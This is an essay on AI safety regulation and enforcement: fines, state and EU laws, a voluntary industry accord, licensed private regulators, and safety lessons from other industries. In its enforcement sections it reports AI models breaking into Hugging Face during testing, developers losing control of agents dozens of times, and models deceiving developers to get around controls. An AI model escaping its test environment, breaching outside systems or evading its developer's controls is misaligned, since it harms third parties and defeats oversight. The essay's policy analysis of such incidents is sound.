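The developer expects the $160 million test to save it $60 million in damages and lost customers, so it comes out $100 million ahead by skipping the test. A fine of more than $100 million would reverse that if the developer were certain to be caught. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. An EU fine can be that large for a company with more than about $6.7 billion in revenue, but the American fines are far too small.

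The states considered higher fines. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York made the same cut for first violations and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied some fines to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The fine for a first violation could have reached 10% of that cost, or $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

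Small fines may still be enough to enforce disclosure. Publishing a summary of tests that a company has already run costs very little, and few companies would risk a fine and bad publicity to avoid it. Breaking the law could also worry business customers and insurers, or help someone win a larger lawsuit against the company. But when obeying the law means giving up eight weeks of sales, a company could choose to pay a $1 million fine instead.

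### Who falls outside the laws

Thresholds for computing power and revenue spare small companies the paperwork, and a developer can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply to it. But computing power and revenue are only rough measures of danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Better training methods make this problem worse over time. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026, an equally capable one would take about 0.7 × 10^26 in 2027, which is below the American threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting in 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

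The revenue threshold can exclude a well-funded company with little revenue. In 2025, investors valued the AI company Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion before it had released a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, SB 53 would require it to report critical safety incidents, but not to write a safety framework. The company couldn't be fined under the Act even for failing to report, because the fines apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

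Companies can't easily escape these laws by moving their headquarters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide. About a fifth of Americans live in California, New York or Illinois, which is too many customers to give up. But a company can withhold a particular product. In 2024, Meta said it wouldn't release an upcoming model in the European Union because its rules were too unpredictable. Companies can also move testing more easily than sales, because an unreleased model has no customers yet.

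The state laws could also lose their force even if no company moves. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers. A single federal law could be stricter or weaker than the state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from June 2026, includes sections on transparency and on audits by "independent verification organizations".

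### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required at that level. OpenAI considered the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, according to Fortune (2026). California's attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53.

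The dispute shows a weakness of laws that rely on companies' own plans. OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence, and it benefits if a regulator accepts its explanation of what it meant. A regulator could reduce this problem by interpreting unclear promises in the way that best protects the public, much as courts often interpret unclear insurance policies in the customer's favor.

SB 53 also didn't cover the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Earlier drafts were broader, but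 the legislature limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer may therefore not have to report a near miss, although near misses are the best warning of a disaster that has never happened. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks that settling for the narrower version was a mistake.

The state has turned to older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on October 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The eight states that sued in October focused mainly on what ChatGPT told its users, but California's case is about how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Bonta's office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI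 had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

California's suit against OpenAI claims that the company misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, though no court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A company spokesperson said the suit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

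California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a court found 64,000 violations by OpenAI and applied the full rate, the company would owe $160 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models, and these measures could cost much more than the penalties. California's general law against unfair business practices could therefore be a stronger deterrent than its law on AI safety.

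By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, The Next Web reported. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The investigations would test how the Act applies to accidents that happen while models are being tested.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches another company's servers arguably counts as that. Some duties also begin before release, such as notifying the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for computing power. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*,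 concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report similar ones in future. If the exemption does cover these tests, Europe's strictest rules won't apply during a period when a model can already harm outsiders.

### A promise without a penalty

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord followed a June order that invited developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release.

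The accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives their reports. Most of this is a plan for managing risk, but the companies also promise one result. They will ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Three of the six companies had already disclosed that their models reached beyond their test environments.

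The outside audits could be valuable if the auditors are good and the companies listen to them. But the accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The audit reports go to each company's own board. The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will write much of the detail themselves.

The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast a company can develop or release models, so in Gan's economic model companies race as fast as before. In the earlier example with a rival, each company gains $100 million by releasing first, whatever the other does. An audit removes that incentive only if the company would lose more from a bad report than it gains by hurrying. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies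 for "accepting responsibility".

A voluntary promise can still have legal force. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that signed the accord and then ignored it could face a similar claim. The risk of such a claim slightly makes up for the accord's lack of penalties, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less next time.

The lawmakers who wrote the three state laws have asked companies to go further. In September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that outsiders would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The lawmakers said that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. Companies would need to be sure that such an agreement didn't violate antitrust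 law.

### Closing the gap that the break-in exposed

The simplest remedy is to amend the existing laws. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and exposing its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection against models that get around their own developer's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

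The AI Central newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* criticises the reforms that AI companies support, arguing that audits and outside evaluators do nothing about the faulty engineering that let OpenAI's models escape. This criticism is fair for audits of paperwork, but OpenAI's proposal does address monitoring and security during tests. A more serious problem is that monitoring works only if someone acts on the alarm. A law could require developers to stop a test within a fixed time after an alarm, and inspectors could check compliance from the records.

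### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark want governments to create a market for regulation. The government would decide what results it wants and license private companies that can show they are able to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these private regulators, which could set rules, inspect the developers' systems and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could presumably revoke the licence of one that failed. Because the regulators would compete for customers, they would have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking AI, including AI systems that monitor other AI.

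This arrangement would set a rule about results but leave the methods flexible. It might suit banks, where a regulator could continually sample transactions and count the mistakes. Private regulators could also work in many countries, so each government wouldn't need to build its own team of experts from scratch. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the system wouldn't work everywhere. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the private regulators' customers.

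Developers may choose the least demanding regulator. Suppose one private regulator insists on the full eight-week test, and another accepts a quick check that finds nothing. The strict regulator's clients release models that each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and the lax regulator's clients release models that each have a 5% chance. If each group makes 20 independent releases, there is a 36% chance that the lax regulator's clients cause no disaster and a 33% chance that the strict regulator's clients cause at least one. The government therefore can't reliably tell the two regulators apart from their records, but developers know right away that the strict one's test will lose them eight weeks of sales.

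Competition between regulators could then become another race to the bottom. The small number of frontier developers makes this more likely, because losing one client would badly hurt a regulator that has only two or three. Governments could assign regulators to developers instead of letting the developers choose, but this would reduce competition between regulators, which is the main attraction of the idea. Governments would still need enough expertise to judge the regulators' work.

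### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a law that would go well beyond the accord. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block training it considered too dangerous. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

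The waiting period is a rule about methods, and it should be fairly easy to check. An evaluator inside the company can see when a model was ready and when researchers started using it. If every company has to wait, each also loses much of its reason to hurry, because waiting doesn't put it behind its rivals. But someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait by building several models in a row, each only slightly better than the last. Developers in other countries wouldn't have to wait unless their governments passed similar laws.

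The power to block training could help prevent rare disasters, which fines and lawsuits handle badly, because officials can use it before the harm happens. But they would have to judge a risk that nobody can measure well, and they could misuse the power. The Trump administration would have had much more leverage in its dispute with Anthropic over military use if it could also have blocked the company's training. A law could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing companies a quick appeal to a court.

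Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Here the phrase means that leading companies want rules that keep out competitors, though it usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. Safety rules can keep out competitors even if the people who propose them are sincere. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. AI Central argues that companies that publish their models for anyone to download would suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers and compliance staff than the biggest labs.

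The revenue threshold in the state laws addresses part of this objection because it exempts the smallest companies from most duties. It helps less with a company that has just crossed the threshold. Illinois will make the problem slightly worse if it divides the cost of running the law equally among large developers. The statute calls for "pro rata" shares, and basing them on revenue would be fairer to newcomers.

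Companies also invite suspicion when they ask for rules they could already follow easily, because such rules mainly hurt their rivals. Amodei's waiting period is different because it would most burden whichever company has the strongest model. Recent American AI laws give more reason to worry about weak rules than about rules designed to exclude competitors. California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90%, and California narrowed the incidents that developers have to report. Those changes reduced the burden on the leading companies and did nothing to keep new competitors out.

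## How other industries came to reward safety

Drug companies also gain a lot by being first, yet they rarely skip testing a new medicine. Askell and colleagues thought the likeliest reason was that regulation, liability and customers had together raised the minimum safety standard to a level most people accept. They allowed that another reason may be that racing to build a big lead is not the best strategy. The history of medicines, cars and aircraft mostly supports their main explanation, though regulators usually did more than customers and usually acted after people had died.

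### Medicines

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. According to the FDA, the American drug regulator, the company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine killed more than 100 people in 15 states.

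The FDA had no authority over drug safety at the time. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the agency could seize the bottles only because the company had called the medicine an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing ethanol. The seizure may have saved as many as 4,000 lives. In 1938 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that evaluated new ones, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

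The new power mattered in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more evidence. She still hadn't approved the drug when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that also made companies prove that their drugs worked, though that requirement wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

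The stricter law probably did substantial harm. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) attributed a marked fall in innovation to the law. It estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and compared the net effect to a tax of 5% to 10% on medicines. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had different rules, so the law may explain only part of the fall. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that the faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators may be too slow partly because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know it existed.

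Drug companies still compete to reach the market first, but they can't do it by skipping trials. A company that spends two years on a trial loses little to a rival that has to do the same. For the same reason, a rule that made both AI companies in the earlier example test would have left both better off. Patents probably help too, because a rival can't legally sell the same drug during the trial. An AI developer that delays a model has no such protection against a rival with a similar one.

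### Cars

Ford made safety a selling point in 1956. Its new cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to protect the driver's chest, and buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The evidence for this was poor, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before and the whole car market shrank in 1956.

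Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for cars in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. The rate had already been falling for decades before 1966, so the standards explain only part of the drop.

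Buyers could do more to reward safety once they had a way to compare cars. The American government began publishing crash test results in 1979 and added star ratings in the 1990s. In 1994 government researchers checked the tests against real head-on collisions and found that drivers wearing seat belts were 20% to 25% less likely to die in cars with good results than in cars with poor ones. In Europe, the Rover 100 got one star in the first round of a similar programme in 1997, and Rover stopped making it by the end of that year, though it was an old design that Rover might soon have dropped anyway.

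Carmakers also learned to build for the test. In 2012 an American institute funded by insurers began crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested.

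The American star ratings also covered only the people inside the car, so buyers could not use them to find a car that was less dangerous to pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths in the United States rose by about 80% between 2009 and 2022, while other road deaths rose by less than 20%. Phones, road design and larger vehicles may all have contributed. The European programme has tested pedestrian protection from the start, which shows that a rating can also cover people outside the car.

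### Aircraft

In July 2011 American Airlines, for years a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but within weeks it decided instead to put more efficient engines on its existing 737 and call it the 737 MAX. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. It left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

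Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that this arrangement and the pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the crashes. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unrepaired design could cause about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

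Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, which cost the company more than $20 billion. Few companies have paid so much for a safety failure, but airlines couldn't easily switch suppliers because Airbus, the only other large one, had a waiting list of several years. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight.

Aviation is one of the safest industries. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator's legal power to refuse approval isn't enough if the manufacturer does most of the checking. Some AI laws similarly let developers write their own safety plans or choose their own auditors.

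### Grades in restaurant windows

Governments can also publish safety information and let customers respond to it. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. After a television report in November 1997 showed filthy kitchens, the county began issuing cards with a grade of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examines inspections from 1996 to 1998 and the revenue of 13,544 restaurants. Cities within the county made the cards compulsory at different times, which helped separate the effect of the cards from other changes.

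Before restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, their revenue didn't respond to changes in their hygiene. The cards raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and lowered it by about 1% at those with a C. Hygiene scores rose by about 5%. Some of that increase came from generous inspectors, since suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A.

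Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%, which became their most influential result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the evidence doesn't support this result. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the county introduced the cards, and admissions fell as the outbreak faded. The original method gives nearly the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that never changed their grading. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. By the time they published, nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grades, often after debates in which people cited the 20% figure.

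The cards therefore changed where people spent their money, but there is no good evidence that fewer people became ill. A safety grade for AI could have the same weakness, and the extra revenue from a good grade might not pay for much testing. A developer would need annual revenue of about $2.8 billion for a 5.7% increase to cover the $160 million test in the eight-week example, even if the extra sales added no costs.

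Reputation had already made some restaurants cleaner before the cards existed. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones, because a bad meal at one branch can put customers off the whole chain. Restaurants in tourist areas, which have few regular customers, tend to be dirtier, according to Choices, a magazine about food and farming policy. But only about a quarter of the county's restaurants met the standard for an A before the cards.

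Some restaurants also relied on a reputation that others had built. Before the cards, franchised Burger King branches scored almost five points lower than company-run ones, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. Downstream firms that build on a famous AI model could similarly benefit from its reputation while doing little safety work of their own.

The details of disclosure matter too. Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to publish their grades online, and *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that they did so after only 58% of inspections. Among A-grade restaurants, the best were less likely to publish than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. Customers therefore couldn't assume, as the economic theory of voluntary disclosure predicts they should, that a missing grade was a bad one. Putting the information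 where people make their choice also helps. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) found that when San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others.

### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That summer, Congress required companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records. The records were already on a government website, but few people visited it, and adding up a company's record from the entries for each mine was hard.

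*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies that had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't file such reports. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% more at the first group of mines, and injuries fell by 13% more. The coal mines in that group also became less productive, which cost them about 0.9% of revenue.

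The two groups had followed similar trends for a decade, and had reacted alike to a 2006 safety law that followed other fatal accidents and applied to every mine. This is some evidence against the explanation that public anger after the explosion affected the bigger, better-known companies more. Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. When a company reported receiving an imminent-danger order, its shares lost an average of 0.41%, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Funds with a stated preference for socially responsible investment sold the most. These investors were reacting to harm to workers, so disclosure can sometimes lower a company's share price for harming people who aren't its customers.

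Penalties may have a larger effect. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) examined coal mines that inspectors had cited for "flagrant" violations, which carried fines of up to $220,000. Injuries at these mines then fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. The other study covers mines in general, not just recently cited ones, so the two aren't directly comparable.

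Allmendinger and colleagues cite the mine study as evidence that disclosure could make AI companies safer. A serious weakness of the comparison is that mining companies had official records to publish. Government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and record what they find. Nobody inspects AI developers like this, and AI companies reported fewer than 2% of the AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

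### Would the same pressures work for AI?

Five conditions helped these industries become safer: visible harm, identifiable victims, repeat customers, an agreed test and a regulator that could withhold approval. No industry had all five from the beginning, and AI meets some of them better than others.

The elixir killed people within weeks, and doctors knew which of their patients it had killed. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged is just as easy to see, but the harm from disinformation is harder to see.

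AI companies depend on repeat customers even more than restaurants do, because many people use the same assistant every day. The companies therefore have a strong reason to fix faults that their customers experience. But customers could use an assistant daily for years without learning whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

Nobody has shown that AI models with better safety test scores cause less harm after release, which is the kind of evidence the 1994 study provided for crash tests. For common faults, such as agents exceeding their instructions, researchers could check this fairly soon by comparing scores with businesses' own records of those faults. They can't do so for disasters that have never happened. The SUVs with one strong side also suggest that AI developers may fix whatever testers measure and little else.

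Only the power to withhold approval can prevent the first disaster, because a regulator can use it before anyone is hurt. American states don't require approval before a developer releases a model, although the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. An AI regulator with the FDA's powers would have a harder job than the FDA. A drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers, while AI models have broken into other companies' computers during tests. A drug company can also stop selling a harmful drug, but a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. As the 1962 law showed, a cautious regulator can also do a lot of harm that nobody notices.

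### The cases that history leaves out

Medicines, cars, aircraft and mines are famous examples because something went badly wrong and a government responded. They can't show how often markets make products safe without a disaster or a law. Suppose 100 industries start selling a risky new product. In 90 of them, buyers and insurers keep it reasonably safe, and in the other 10, a disaster leads to a law. A historian who studies only those 10 will wrongly conclude that safety always requires regulation.

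Private pressure has sometimes made products safer. American insurers worried about electrical fires began supporting a testing laboratory in 1894, and its UL mark still appears on many appliances. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how the video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms and improved its encryption after people criticised its security during the Covid pandemic. Government also played a part in both cases, since many local governments wrote UL's standards into their rules and American regulators took action against Zoom. Both products mainly endangered the people who used them.

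The historical record can also make markets look better than they are, because some harms take decades to notice. American drivers bought leaded petrol for about 50 years before regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s. For most of that time it would have looked like a product the market had made safe enough, even though it was poisoning children. A fair count would start with risky new products chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and follow each one long enough to catch slow harms.
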